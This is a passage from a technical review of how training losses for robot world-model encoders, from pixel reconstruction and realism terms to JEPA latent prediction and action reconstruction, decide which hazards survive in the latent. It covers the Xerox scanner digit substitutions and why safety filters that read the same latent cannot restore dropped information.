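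Blau and Michaeli found the same behaviour in trained networks. They trained 98 encoder-decoder pairs on images of handwritten digits, varying the rate and the weight on realism. At two bits per digit, an encoder can send only four different messages. With a strong realism term, the decoder turned those four messages into a wide variety of clean, natural-looking digits, most of which did not match the original digit. Decoders trained only for low distortion produced blurrier images that were more accurate on average. Adding a perceptual distance to the squared error weakened the conflict between accuracy and realism but did not remove it.

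Current image compressors have the problem at full scale. According to *Advances in Diffusion-Based Generative Compression* (2026), reconstructions at extremely low bit rates can look highly realistic while containing large-scale structures that the decoder made up. *Flux as a Codec* (2026) warns that its decoder may invent or alter content, which makes the output unsuitable as evidence without further checks. *A Taxonomy of Miscompressions* (2024) proposes the term "miscompression" for a reconstruction error that changes the meaning of an image or of a detail in it. It focuses on forensic work, where investigators often study an object or a person in the background.

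Invented content is not always convincing. *Rethinking Generative Image Compression at Extremely Low Bitrates* (2026) found that when existing compressors are pushed below their normal rates, objects bend into implausible shapes or vanish, which a careful viewer could notice. In principle, though, a decoder that receives no bits could produce a perfect natural photograph of something else.

Training a compressor for realism can also preserve useful information better than training it for low pixel error. *Diff-ICMH* (2025) fed original and compressed images to an image classifier and measured how much the classifier's internal features differed. Compressors built for low pixel error stayed closer to the originals in the shallowest layer, but one trained for realism stayed closer in the deeper layers, which carry more of an image's meaning. Losing a small object can still have little effect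 on the average feature difference, as it can on average pixel error.

Invented detail affects engineers who look at decoded frames to check what a latent contains, and any control policy that takes decoded frames as input. It does not directly affect a planner that works on latents, because that planner does not use the decoded frames.

### The Xerox scanners

*Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents* (Kriesel, 2013) reports that the Xerox WorkCentre, a widely used office machine, produced copies that looked clean but contained wrong numbers. The copy of a construction plan gave one room an area of about 22 square metres and a much larger room next to it an area of 14. In a scanned cost table, a 65 became an 85, which was noticed only because such tables normally list their figures in ascending order. Text recognition was switched off, so the machine had altered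 the image itself.

Kriesel traces the errors to a compression method that cuts the page into small segments and groups the ones that look alike. The machine stores one segment from each group and uses it in place of the others. When the software put a small 6 into a group of 8s, the copy showed a crisp 8 instead.

The matching rule works as a distortion measure with a cut-off. It compares shapes, and in small type a 6 differs from an 8 by only a few pixels. The rule gave those pixels the same weight whether they belonged to a page number or to a dose of medicine. Nobody had trained these scanners for realism, but their mistakes still looked realistic, because every stored segment came from a real character and wasn't blurred. A lossless version of the method also stores the difference between each segment and its stand-in, but Xerox's machines seem to have skipped that step.

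Part of the behaviour was deliberate. A Xerox vice president told Kriesel that the company knew about character substitution in the compression mode labelled "normal", and the manuals mentioned it, although Xerox's support staff had been unaware of it. The company recommended a higher quality setting, but Kriesel reproduced the errors at that setting too. Xerox confirmed an eight-year-old software bug that could alter numbers in every compression mode, and began issuing patches for hundreds of thousands of machines.

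### Losses defined by a target

If appearance is a poor guide to importance, a designer can specify what matters and penalize the encoder for losing information about it. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) proposed this in *The information bottleneck method* to avoid choosing a distortion measure by hand. They argued that the distortion measure determines which features count as relevant, so an arbitrary choice of measure is "an arbitrary feature selection".

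Tishby and colleagues introduce a second variable, $Y$, which the latent $Z$ has to help predict. The encoder minimizes

$$I(Z;X)-\beta\, I(Z;Y).$$

Here $\beta$ multiplies the relevant information, so a larger $\beta$ gives a more detailed latent, the opposite of its effect in the VAE's loss. The distortion measure follows mathematically as the KL divergence between the prediction of $Y$ from the original and the prediction from the latent.

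The designer still chooses $Y$. In Tishby and colleagues' example of recorded speech, $Y$ could be the transcript, which lets the encoder drop the sound of the voice, or the speaker's identity, which lets it drop many of the words.

In the warehouse, suppose $Y$ records whether a block is on the floor. Dropping the block from the latent would save about 0.0114 bits of rate and lose the same amount of relevant information, so an ideal encoder keeps it whenever $\beta$ exceeds 1. That threshold doesn't depend on the block's size in pixels or its rarity. If $Y$ is instead the robot's position, the encoder drops the block at every value of $\beta$, because the block appears independently of the position and so carries no information about it.

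#### Value equivalence

An agent that learns from rewards has an obvious candidate for the target. The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there on, usually with later rewards discounted. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, propose that a model of the environment need only get value calculations right. These calculations use the Bellman update, which takes a policy $\pi$ (a rule for choosing actions) and a function $v$ that gives each state a value:

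$$(\mathcal{T}_\pi v)(s)=\mathbb{E}\big[r(s,a)+\gamma\, v(s')\big].$$

The right-hand side is the expected reward for the next action plus the value of the state it leads to, discounted by $\gamma$. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same update for every policy, function and state. Any other difference between the models adds nothing to the loss.

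The amount of unpenalized error can be large. An environment with ten states and four actions has 360 free transition probabilities. Suppose a model has to give correct updates for five independent value functions, with enough policies to cover all four actions. By Grimm and colleagues' bound, up to 200 of the 360 probabilities may remain undetermined. With ten independent functions, all 360 are determined. As the sets of policies and functions grow, fewer models are equivalent, until only the true model is left.

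Researchers in this field usually present a model's freedom to ignore parts of the environment as an advantage. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) says that value-equivalent models can disregard aspects of the environment unrelated to the task, and that classical methods may waste effort on them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the same point about a closely related loss, which does not penalize errors about features irrelevant to every value function in the chosen class. The loss therefore also does not penalize errors about a hazard that affects none of those functions.

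*Between Rate-Distortion Theory & Value Equivalence in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam and Van Roy, 2022) turns the idea into an explicit distortion measure. Like the earlier value-based measure, it takes the largest squared difference, here between two models' Bellman updates, over all states and all the chosen policies and functions. The paper describes an environment made of many smaller ones that run in parallel, where rewards in the $n$th are at most $1/n$. The paper's algorithm in effect learns only as many of the high-reward parts as it needs for a given level of performance.

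This measure weights a hazard by its effect on reward. Under a distortion limit of 0.01, a simplified model may leave out anything that changes every update by at most 0.1. If the reward function subtracts 0.05 for hitting the block and the collision has no other effect on value, the model can omit the collision, but it has to include it if the deduction is 0.5 and the agent is sure of that deduction. Because the measure takes the largest difference over all states, a hazard counts as much in a rare state as in a common one.

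That protection can disappear when someone turns the measure into a practical loss. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (Rosas, 2026) groups states and actions by how similar their rewards and consequences are. Its performance guarantee uses a worst-case distance, which often takes a lot of computation, so the method minimizes an average over a chosen distribution of states and actions. If that distribution comes from the agent's own experience, situations the agent rarely encounters count for less. The paper also gives conditions under which the average can still be used to assess the worst case.

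#### Users' actions as the target

A designer can also let users' behaviour define what matters. In *Pragmatic Image Compression for Human-in-the-Loop Decision-Making*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2021) trained a compressor to produce images that lead people to act as they would with the originals. During training, each person saw either an original or a compressed image before acting. A discriminator learned to predict from the action which image the person had seen, and the compressor learned to make that prediction harder. The compressor was therefore not penalised for visual differences that did not change anyone's action.

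The compressor preserved different features of the same car photographs depending on the task. When participants had to click on cars that looked cheaper than $20,000, it preserved each car's shape and sportiness and randomized its paint. It preserved the paint and randomized the features that suggest a price when participants had to say whether a car was dark or light. In three tasks with still images, the method needed two to four times fewer bits than baselines that ignored users' behaviour.

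Reddy and colleagues also had 12 people play a driving game using video compressed to 85 bits per frame. They did about as well as with the original video. The compressor kept the upcoming bends and discarded the road further ahead, which did not affect how the players steered at that moment.

In another example, which they did not test, one person drives a ground robot and another flies a quadcopter over a very slow connection. The robot's video should preserve ground obstacles but can lose power lines and tree canopies, while the quadcopter's video should do the opposite. A compressor trained on the ground robot's driver would remove hazards that could bring down the quadcopter. It would also remove any ground hazard the driver habitually overlooks, because the driver acts the same whether or not it is in the picture.

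Like the weights in squared error, the relevance variable, the reward function and the choice of users determine which information the encoder preserves. A target-based loss makes this value choice easier to find, since an engineer has to write down a target, and easier to argue about. But the encoder's selection of which hazards to keep can be no better than that target.

### Six encoders compared

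In *Reconstruction or Semantics?*, Nilaksh, Jha and colleagues (2026) compared six encoders by training world models on about 60,000 robot-arm demonstrations. The models used the same design to predict the next latent and differed only in the encoder and its decoder. None of the encoders had learned from rewards. Three had learned mainly by reconstructing images. The other three, which the researchers call semantic, had learned without a pixel target: SigLIP 2 by matching images with captions, Web-DINO by matching different views of one image, and V-JEPA 2.1 by latent prediction, in which a network predicts features instead of pixels.

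The table shows results for the smaller world models. For policy success, an existing robot policy acted inside each world model's generated video, and two vision-language models judged whether it completed the task. Planning error is the distance between the true actions and those a planner chose when searching for four steps that would reach a given latent. Action recovery is the correlation between the robot's true actions and those another network inferred from the latents. Image similarity is the predicted video's score on SSIM, a standard measure.

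| Encoder | Type | Policy success | Planning error | Action recovery | Image similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 VAE | Reconstruction | 16.9% | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| VA-VAE | Reconstruction | 17.5% | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Cosmos | Reconstruction | 24.4% | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | Semantic | 34.4% | 0.42 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Web-DINO | Semantic | 21.2% | 0.47 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
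| SigLIP 2 | Semantic | 32.5% | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

Every semantic encoder did better on both measures that involve the robot's actions. The policy results are less clear, partly because each success rate has a standard error of three to four percentage points. Web-DINO also scored below Cosmos, although a compressed version of its latents reached 30%. In addition, the policy acted in imagined video, so a world model that makes tasks look easier than they are would score well. The planning and action measures avoid this problem because they compare against actions the robot actually took.

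The two groups also failed in different ways. World models with reconstruction encoders tended to get objects wrong, such as a white basket or a green towel, in frames that otherwise looked coherent. Those with semantic encoders stayed consistent with the task but lost geometric precision. For example, one with V-JEPA 2.1 did not open a drawer far enough. Either kind of error could matter for safety, since a robot must identify an object correctly and locate exactly where it will touch it. In every group, the models reproduced static parts of the scene well but made errors in details relevant to handling objects. The study did not test whether any encoder preserves rare hazards.

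A good general-purpose encoder may not be enough for control either. *Rethinking Representations for World-Action Modeling* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that neither accurate reconstruction nor pretrained visual features alone ensured that a robot learned an effective policy. Its method compresses pretrained features further, using only the loss on the robot's actions to shape what the compressed latent contains. What the latent keeps therefore depends on the actions in the training data, as with Reddy and colleagues' compressor.

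### The case for predicting pixels

Pixel reconstruction is safer than target-based losses in one respect, because it gives every visible object a weight above zero, whether or not anyone thought of it as a hazard. As the rate grows and the squared error falls towards zero, the latent has to encode everything visible. In the warehouse, the ideal coder encodes the block again after about one extra bit per frame, while an encoder that ranks directions by variance needs more than ten. With a value-based loss, by contrast, the distortion can be exactly zero while the block is missing, and if the reward function ignores collisions, adding any amount of capacity will not restore it.

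The measurements on text show that more capacity can help a lot. At 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, 84% of small words were readable after encoding with FLUX.1-dev, the best encoder Wu and colleagues tested, compared with 95% after resizing alone. In Nilaksh and colleagues' experiments, a larger prediction network helped the reconstruction encoders most. With the larger network, the Stable Diffusion VAE scored best on several measures of video quality and its gap in policy success narrowed, but it still trailed the semantic encoders in recovering actions.

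People can also inspect predicted pixels, which helps an engineer who wants to catch a missing obstacle before the robot moves. The survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) notes that image-predicting models produce futures that humans can interpret, but may devote capacity to texture and lighting. Latent models make planning efficient but hide the structure that determines whether a prediction is physically plausible.

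How easily the engineer can tell from a decoded frame that something is missing depends on the decoder. A decoder trained for realism may fill gaps with invented content, while one trained on squared error produces an average, which looks blurred where common detail is missing. But if the block appears in only one frame in 1,000, the average of all frames is almost exactly a clear floor, so its omission leaves no visible blur. To find the omission, the engineer has to compare the decoded frame with the original camera image.

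## How latent prediction can discard unstable motion

In latent prediction, the target is the encoder's own output for the next frame. If the encoder leaves something out of the latent, it is also missing from the target, so the predictor never has to predict it and the loss need not rise. With a pixel loss, the target is the camera image, which the encoder cannot change.

### The standard recipe

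Joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs) are the main family of world models that learn this way. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, reduce the training recipe to two terms. With $\hat z_{t+1}$ as the predicted next latent and $z_{t+1}$ as the encoded one, training minimizes

$$\|\hat z_{t+1}-z_{t+1}\|^2+\lambda\,\mathrm{SIGReg}(Z).$$

The prediction term alone has a trivial solution, known as collapse, in which the encoder maps every frame to the same constant. The predictor is then always right, but the latent is useless. SIGReg prevents collapse by projecting a batch of latents, $Z$, onto many random directions and penalizing any projection that does not look like a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?* (Terver, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes other designs that avoid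 collapse by freezing a pretrained encoder and training only the predictor. In those designs, the loss that trained the encoder has already determined which features survive.

SIGReg controls how the latents spread out, but not which physical quantities produce that spread. The encoder can rescale a feature to variance 1 whatever its size in pixels, so features differ mainly in how predictable they are. Suppose a feature with variance 1 has a correlation of $\rho$ between one frame and the next, and the rest of its movement is random. The best linear prediction then has an average squared error of $1-\rho^2$. A slowly drifting light level with $\rho=0.99$ adds about 0.02 to the loss, while a flicker with $\rho=0.1$ adds 0.99. If the latent has room for only one of them, encoding the light level gives the lower loss, even if the flicker is a warning lamp.

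*Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (2022) shows the effect with images of three dots, one of which stayed still and one of which moved according to the actions. The JEPA methods captured only the stationary dot, while a method based on pixel reconstruction captured both.

Zhu, Penachio and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models*, trained LeWorldModel on scenes with two balls. One bounced freely, and the planner had to steer the other to a target. The distance between two latents had a correlation of 0.40 with the change in the free ball's position and about zero with the change in the controlled ball's position, even though the latents had not collapsed. Planning four steps ahead succeeded in 1.1% of trials, and in 92.4% after they added a training loss on the balls' positions.

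The encoder could leave out one ball because the loss did not require it to represent both. Predictability alone does not explain the omission, because the predictor received the actions and could have used them to predict the controlled ball. The failure also depends on the environment, since the unmodified model came within five percentage points of the improved one on four standard tasks.

An encoder can keep an unpredictable feature if that feature helps to predict others. Levy (2026), in *Predictive Closure*, gives the example of a traffic light, which changes at times that are hard to foresee but helps to predict whether the traffic will stop. Levy's controlled experiments confirmed that such features can become better represented. By the same reasoning, the latent could represent a block that stops the robot on impact, provided the training data contain enough collisions.

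### What a controller needs from the latent

Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026) ask in *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* whether this recipe keeps the information a robot needs to stay upright. Their theory covers linear systems, in which the physical state evolves as $x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Ba_t$. The camera and a linear encoder together map this state to the latent $z_t=Fx_t$, up to a constant offset.

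A mode of such a system is a pattern of motion that the dynamics multiply by a fixed factor $\lambda$ at every step when no action is applied. If $|\lambda|<1$, the mode dies out. If $|\lambda|>1$, the mode is unstable and grows until an action corrects it, like the lean of a pole balanced on its end. If $|\lambda|=1$, the mode is marginally stable and does not die out by itself.

Lemma 1 of the paper assumes that the actions can correct every unstable or marginally stable mode and that the camera observations determine the full state. A controller that sees only the latents can then bring the system to rest if and only if there is no nonzero direction $v$ with

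$$Av=\lambda v,\qquad Fv=0,\qquad |\lambda|\ge 1.$$

In other words, the encoder must not hide any mode that fails to die out.

One of the paper's test systems has a growing variable $u$ and a decaying variable $s$:

$$u_{t+1}=1.25\,u_t+a_t,\qquad s_{t+1}=0.85\,s_t+0.6\,a_t.$$

Suppose the encoder keeps only $s$, and two robots start with the same $s$, but one has $u=0$ and the other has $u=0.01$. Their latents are identical, so any deterministic controller takes the same actions for both. The gap between their values of $u$ grows by a quarter at every step, reaching 0.87 after 20 steps and 8.1 after 30. No controller can therefore bring both robots to rest, even if it uses past latents.

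This argument proves one direction of the lemma. Toso and colleagues prove the other by constructing a controller that estimates the state from the history of latents and acts on the estimate. The estimate becomes accurate because any mode that cannot be inferred from the latents dies out on its own.

### A perfect loss without the growing variable

Lemma 2 states that, for some unstable systems and training data, an encoder can minimize the whole JEPA loss while dropping every unstable and marginally stable mode. The two-variable system shows how. Suppose $s$ has a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 0.3 across the training frames, and the encoder outputs $z=s/0.3$. The latent then follows the rule

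$$z_{t+1}=0.85\,z_t+2a_t,$$

which a predictor can learn exactly, so the prediction error is zero. Because $z$ is a standard Gaussian, SIGReg is also at its minimum. Neither term can go any lower, whatever the value of the coefficient $\lambda$ in the loss, and the latent contains no information about $u$.

A robot with $s=0$ and $u=0.01$ therefore has the same latent as a perfectly balanced one. A controller designed to hold the latent at zero does nothing while the robot falls, and every latent prediction remains correct.

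The lemma proves only that such a minimum exists. An encoder that stored $u$ instead could also predict perfectly, using a factor of 1.25, so which one it stores depends on the data and on training. When Toso and colleagues trained a one-dimensional latent on this system, the model's growing direction was far from the true one, and the resulting controller failed. Their data varied much less along $u$ (a starting standard deviation of 0.01) than along $s$ (0.3). They argue that this is realistic, because a robot that avoids falling rarely visits the states that would reveal the instability.

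A larger latent may still omit $u$. Under a pixel loss, extra bits eventually restore a missing block because omitting it always adds some error. In this example, omitting $u$ adds no error, so training does not push the encoder to include it, even when the latent has room.

Lutkus, Lindemann and Tu (2026) prove a more general result in *Learning Stabilizing Latent Feedback Controllers via Multi-Step Backward Losses* that covers latents with more dimensions than there are unstable modes. They studied a flexible arm with 40 state variables and one unstable mode. Their theorem implies that a linear encoder with 39 latent dimensions can minimize the loss and still omit only that mode. A linear encoder is guaranteed to omit nothing only if it has 40 latent dimensions and the latents are spread out along all of them.

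Predicting further ahead does not help either. Many JEPA world models train on multi-step predictions, and Terver and colleagues got their best results on real robot-arm data with six steps. But the model that Lutkus and colleagues construct omits the unstable motion and still minimizes the loss at every prediction horizon, because its latent forecasts remain exact.

### Reconstructing the actions

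Toso and colleagues' remedy is to make the latents reveal what the robot did. A small decoder receives the latent at the start of a window of $H$ steps and the latent at the end, and it has to reconstruct all the actions in between. The loss is the average squared error

$$\frac1H\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}\|\hat a_{t+k}-a_{t+k}\|^2,$$

and it takes the place of SIGReg. It also discourages collapse, because constant latents contain no information about the actions. The closest earlier method, in *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026), reconstructs a single action from two consecutive latents.

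The two-variable system shows why a longer window can matter. Over one step, the encoder that keeps only $s$ passes the test, since $a_t=(z_{t+1}-0.85z_t)/2$. Over two steps, the actions shift $s$ by $0.51a_0+0.6a_1$. The action sequences $(0.2, 0)$ and $(0, 0.17)$ both shift $s$ by 0.102, so a decoder that sees only $s$ cannot distinguish them, although they shift $u$ by 0.25 and 0.17 respectively. A latent that contains both variables determines both actions.

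Theorem 1 generalizes this for linear systems. If the training actions are varied enough and a linear decoder reconstructs them exactly, the encoder preserves every direction of the state that $H$ steps of actions can reach. Any unstable mode within that reach survives. Exact reconstruction is possible only if

$$mH\le\min\{d,n\},$$

where $m$ is the number of values in each action, $d$ the size of the latent and $n$ the size of the state.

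This condition is demanding. In the example, a window of two steps needs a latent with two dimensions, which is the whole state. The same holds for any linear system with a single motor that influences every mode, because moving the system purely along an unstable mode takes as many steps as there are state variables. The theorem's guarantee that an unstable mode is preserved therefore applies to these systems only if the encoder discards nothing.

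Toso and colleagues do not require exact reconstruction in practice, but use the loss to encourage the encoder to keep the unstable modes. A second theorem gives some support for this by showing that, under some further conditions, the directions that actions affect most converge to the unstable modes as the window gets longer. This should make those modes easier for a network to learn. For example, ten steps after an action, its effect on $u$ has grown to about 7.5 times its initial size, while its effect on $s$ has shrunk to about 0.23 times its initial size.

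### Results on three simulated systems

CartPole is a standard test in which a cart moves sideways to balance a pole. Toso and colleagues gave each model ten trials of 300 steps and tried three ways of choosing actions. A linear controller approximates the learned dynamics near the balanced position with a linear model and computes a fixed feedback rule from it. A sampling planner tries many action sequences in the full model, and a gradient planner repeatedly adjusts one sequence to improve it.

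| Training loss | Linear controller | Sampling planner | Gradient planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step prediction and SIGReg | 0% | 100% | 90% |
| Multi-step prediction and SIGReg | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| One-step prediction and action reconstruction | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The encoder received the positions and speeds of the cart and pole as numbers alongside the images, and its latent had 192 dimensions for a state of four variables, so a lack of input or capacity does not explain the zeros. But the two planners succeeded, so the SIGReg encoders, unlike the encoder in Lemma 2, had kept some information about the pole's lean. Toso and colleagues conclude that these models kept enough information for planners that search the full model, although the models' behaviour close to balance was too inaccurate for a linear controller.

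The evidence from Walker2D, a two-legged robot, is stronger because the sampling planner also failed there with SIGReg. The robot moved forward an average of 0.06 metres after training with one-step prediction and 0.66 metres with multi-step prediction. With action reconstruction, it moved 9.15 metres, compared with 14.43 metres when the planner used the true simulator.

In PointMaze, where a point-like robot moves through a U-shaped maze, nothing is unstable and the losses performed about equally well. One-step prediction with action reconstruction succeeded in 100% of trials with the sampling planner and 80% with both the linear controller and the gradient planner. Multi-step prediction with SIGReg succeeded in 90% with the sampling planner, 60% with the linear controller and 100% with the gradient planner. Each figure comes from ten trials, so the two losses differ by one or two successes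 with each method.

The remedy was less reliable with frozen encoders, where the new loss could train only a small layer on top. With the pretrained encoder iBOT and multi-step prediction, the linear controller balanced the pole in every trial, but no version built on DINOv2, another pretrained encoder, produced a working linear controller. Near the balanced position, DINOv2's latents moved more than 20 times as far as the physical state, and the predictors did not reliably represent balance as a point of rest.

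### Hazards that actions do not influence

Action reconstruction gives weight to a feature only if it helps to infer what the robot did. A forklift that crosses the aisle on its own schedule does not help, so the encoder can drop it without increasing the loss. In the three-dot experiment from 2022, a method trained to infer actions captured the dot that the actions controlled and ignored the stationary one.

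The warehouse block is also stationary. In the linear theory, its position is a mode with a factor of exactly 1 that no action can correct. Lemma 1 excludes such modes by assumption, and Theorem 1 does not cover them because actions cannot affect them. A robot whose encoder satisfies the theorem could therefore stay upright and still steer into the block.

*Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models* (2022), an earlier paper on inferring actions, acknowledges this limit. It divides the world into a part that actions influence and a part that evolves independently of them, and warns that the controllable part "will not be sufficient for solving the task" in general. But it argues that in most realistic settings, events that matter for the task do affect the controllable part. A collision that stops the robot is such an event, but its effect appears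 in the training data only after the robot has hit something.

The loss also does not keep irrelevant information out of the latent. *CF-JEPA* (2026) points out that neither SIGReg nor action reconstruction separates what the robot controls from what it does not, so background movement can still affect the latent.

### Reconstructing the whole trajectory

Lutkus and colleagues, working at the same time as Toso and colleagues, bring back a decoder. Their backward loss encodes only the starting state, runs the latent model forward for $T$ steps and compares each decoded forecast with the true physical state:

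$$\frac{1}{T+1}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\|D(\hat z_t)-x_t\|^2.$$

The encoder again cannot change the target. If the latent omits an unstable mode, the forecast error grows with every step, whereas the error from omitting a stable mode fades.

A longer forecast gives unstable modes more weight in the error. In the two-variable system with no actions and starting spreads of 0.01 for $u$ and 0.3 for $s$, a latent with room for only one variable must omit the other. At the first step, omitting $s$ adds 900 times as much squared error as omitting $u$. The error from omitting $u$ grows with each step, and for forecasts of 16 steps or more, it is the larger of the two over the whole forecast. An engineer who shortens the forecast to speed up training may therefore also cause the encoder to drop the growing variable.

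For linear systems, Lutkus and colleagues prove that a sufficiently long forecast preserves the unstable modes closely enough for control, and that a suitable controller computed from the latent model alone stabilizes the real system. In most cases, the latent needs only as many dimensions as there are unstable and marginally stable modes. They also show that a one-step forecast is not enough, by constructing systems for which every fixed feedback rule that stabilizes the learned one-step model fails to stabilize the real system.

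Their tests on the linearized flexible arm used a four-dimensional latent and five regularizers, with eight random starts each. Of the 40 models trained with the backward loss, none gave a stabilizing controller with forecasts of up to ten steps, but 39 did with 20 steps. Models trained only to predict latents almost always failed, except when SIGReg acted on the states that the arm actually visited, as it does in LeWorldModel. In that case, all eight models succeeded for horizons from 2 to 20 steps. This was at the most favourable of four regularizer strengths, but it shows that the omission in Lemma 2 is a possible, not inevitable, outcome of the standard recipe.

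The backward loss also has training problems. When the arm had three unstable modes, none of 80 runs at any forecast length found all three from the usual random start. All 80 did when Lutkus and colleagues set the latent model's initial growth rate to match the data and held it there for the first 500 training steps.

Lutkus and colleagues have two main criticisms of action reconstruction. First, the theorem behind it applies only when reconstruction is exact. Exact reconstruction requires a large enough latent, and nobody enforces it in practice. Second, even with exact reconstruction, the theorem shows only that some stabilizing controller exists. To compute one from the learned model, an engineer also needs the latent's next value to depend only on its current value and the action, not on anything the encoder discarded.

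They also acknowledge that action reconstruction has practical advantages. Their theory assumes direct access to the full physical state, while Toso and colleagues allow indirect observations in their theory and used camera images in their experiments. With a camera, the backward loss would naturally reconstruct pixels at every step, which takes far more computation. Reconstructing pixels would also give the warehouse block its small pixel weight again. The error from omitting a stationary block stays the same from step to step, so a longer forecast raises the block's weight relative to motions that fade and lowers it relative to motions that grow.

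## Why later safety checks cannot restore what was dropped

Most safety filters and runtime monitors for world models read the same latent as the planner, so they lack the same information. If the planner overlooks the block on the warehouse floor because the encoder dropped it, a filter or monitor that reads that latent won't have the information it needs to stop the robot.

A fiber is the set of physical states that an encoder maps to the same latent. If the encoder ignores the block, one fiber contains the clear floor and every version of that floor with the block somewhere on it. A filter that takes in only the latent and the proposed action gives the same answer for all of these states. Driving forward is safe in some of them and causes a collision in others, so the filter must be wrong about at least one. In their maze study, Mootz and colleagues prove this for any function of the latent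 and the action, including learned safety values and monitors of model error. More training does not help, because the filter receives the same input in the safe and unsafe states.

The designer can still choose which mistake the filter makes. A strict threshold stops the robot on clear floors, and a lenient one lets it hit blocks. A filter that stops the robot at random does so equally often whether the floor is clear or blocked.

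### Losses at the sensor and losses at the encoder

Information can be lost in the camera or in the encoder before it reaches the filter. If two physical states produce the same camera image, every encoder maps them to the same latent, whatever the distortion measure. If the images differ but the latents are the same, the encoder discarded the difference, and a different training loss might have kept it. A second encoder that reads the camera image can therefore recover what the first one discarded, but not what the camera did not capture.

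The warehouse block is visible in the image, so if it is lost, the loss occurs in the encoder. But an ordinary camera barely registers the temperature of a pan, so most of that information is missing before the image is encoded.

### Hazards the camera does not show

*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) tested such a hazard on a real robot arm. The arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate, and the safety filter had to lift the pan before the wax passed 72°C. An ordinary camera shows that some wax has melted, while an infrared camera measures the heat directly. Kim and colleagues trained one world model on ordinary images and another on both kinds, then tested a filter built on each in 20 trials. The filter without infrared failed to lift the pan in 85% of its trials, while the one with infrared lifted it every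 time.

Kim and colleagues trained a linear probe on the encoded images to find out how much each camera reveals about overheating. They used the probe's predictions to estimate a lower bound on the mutual information between the image and the safety label, then divided this bound by the label's entropy. A score of 1 means that the image fully determines the label.

| Input | Normalized mutual information | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
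|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary camera | 0.221 | 0.870 | 0.626 |
| Infrared camera | 0.801 | 0.969 | 0.983 |
| Both | 0.853 | 0.979 | 0.988 |

An engineer who looked only at accuracy might have approved the ordinary camera. When most samples are safe, a classifier can score well by nearly always answering "safe". The ordinary camera's balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy on safe samples with accuracy on unsafe samples, was not far above the chance level of 0.5.

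The same problem appeared when Kim and colleagues used the world models to predict 16 steps ahead. The camera-only model classified 83% of the test samples correctly, whereas always answering "safe" would have scored about 90%. Most of its errors were false alarms, and in one case it predicted overheating even though the arm was lifting the pan. A filter gains little by learning to lift the pan if the model predicts harm whether the arm lifts or waits, which may explain the 85% failure rate.

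The probe reads encoded images, so a low score could also mean that the encoder discarded a visible clue. That is less likely here because Kim and colleagues also trained the whole world model, including the encoder, to predict the safety label.

In a simulated version, a vehicle overheats inside a hot region, but its burn marks become visible to the ordinary camera only after it leaves. The camera-only filter learned to keep the vehicle inside the region, where it went on overheating without any visible evidence of a failure.

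#### Full and empty bottles

In another experiment, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either full of rice or empty, and the hazard was a spill. The camera shows a spill clearly once it has happened, with a normalized mutual information of 0.962, but does not show beforehand whether the bottle is full. Kim and colleagues ran 50 trials with a full bottle. For more than half of the action sequences that caused a spill, the camera-only model had assigned a spill a probability below 0.2. A model that also received data from a touch sensor on the gripper made this mistake only once.

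Kim and colleagues then recalibrated both filters with conformal prediction, which uses recorded failures to set a threshold. If new trials resemble the recorded ones, each filter lets through at most a chosen share of future failures, here about 12%. The table shows how often each filter then allowed the arm to pour in 50 trials with each bottle.

| Filter | Full bottle | Empty bottle |
|---|---|---|
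| Camera only | 14% | 18% |
| Camera and touch | 14% | 60% |

Calibration brought both filters close to the target for spills, but the camera-only filter achieved this by also refusing most harmless pours. It treated full and empty bottles almost alike, as one would expect when both produce nearly the same latent.

#### Extra sensors during training

An extra sensor used in training can help even if the robot lacks it during operation. Kim and colleagues trained a third wax model that received only ordinary images but had to reconstruct both the ordinary and infrared images, which added infrared errors to the distortion measure. With this model's filter, the robot lifted the pan in all 20 trials.

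The new loss did not make the camera more informative (normalized mutual information was 0.15, no better than before). Apparently the model had learned that lifting the pan reduces the danger, but it still could not estimate the wax's temperature. On a brightness scale where 0.75 corresponds to the 72°C limit, the filter intervened at 0.52 on average (standard deviation 0.21), while the filter with infrared input intervened at 0.70 (standard deviation 0.07). Lifting a pan too early does little harm, but a robot whose safe action is disruptive, such as an emergency stop on a busy production line, would gain less from this remedy.

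### An exact model of a failing system

When the encoder drops a hazard, the sensor data still contain it. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) reports that when a world model is shown an unfamiliar maze, its encoder and decoder may reproduce the agent and the goal in their correct positions but surround them with the walls of a maze from the training data. The model then predicts future steps in the wrong maze. The paper attributes such failures mainly to gaps in the training data.

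A robot that plans with the wrong walls will eventually bump into a real one, and its predictions will then visibly fail. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, construct a system whose predictions never fail. It has two variables, which change at the rates

$$\dot x_1=u,\qquad \dot x_2=b\,x_1-a\,x_2,$$

where $u$ is the action. The encoder keeps $x_1$ and discards $x_2$. The latent is then $z=x_1$, and the latent model $\dot z=u$ is exactly right. The function

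$$h=(1-x_1)-\ell\,x_2,\qquad \ell>0,$$

measures safety, and the system is safe as long as $h$ is at least zero.

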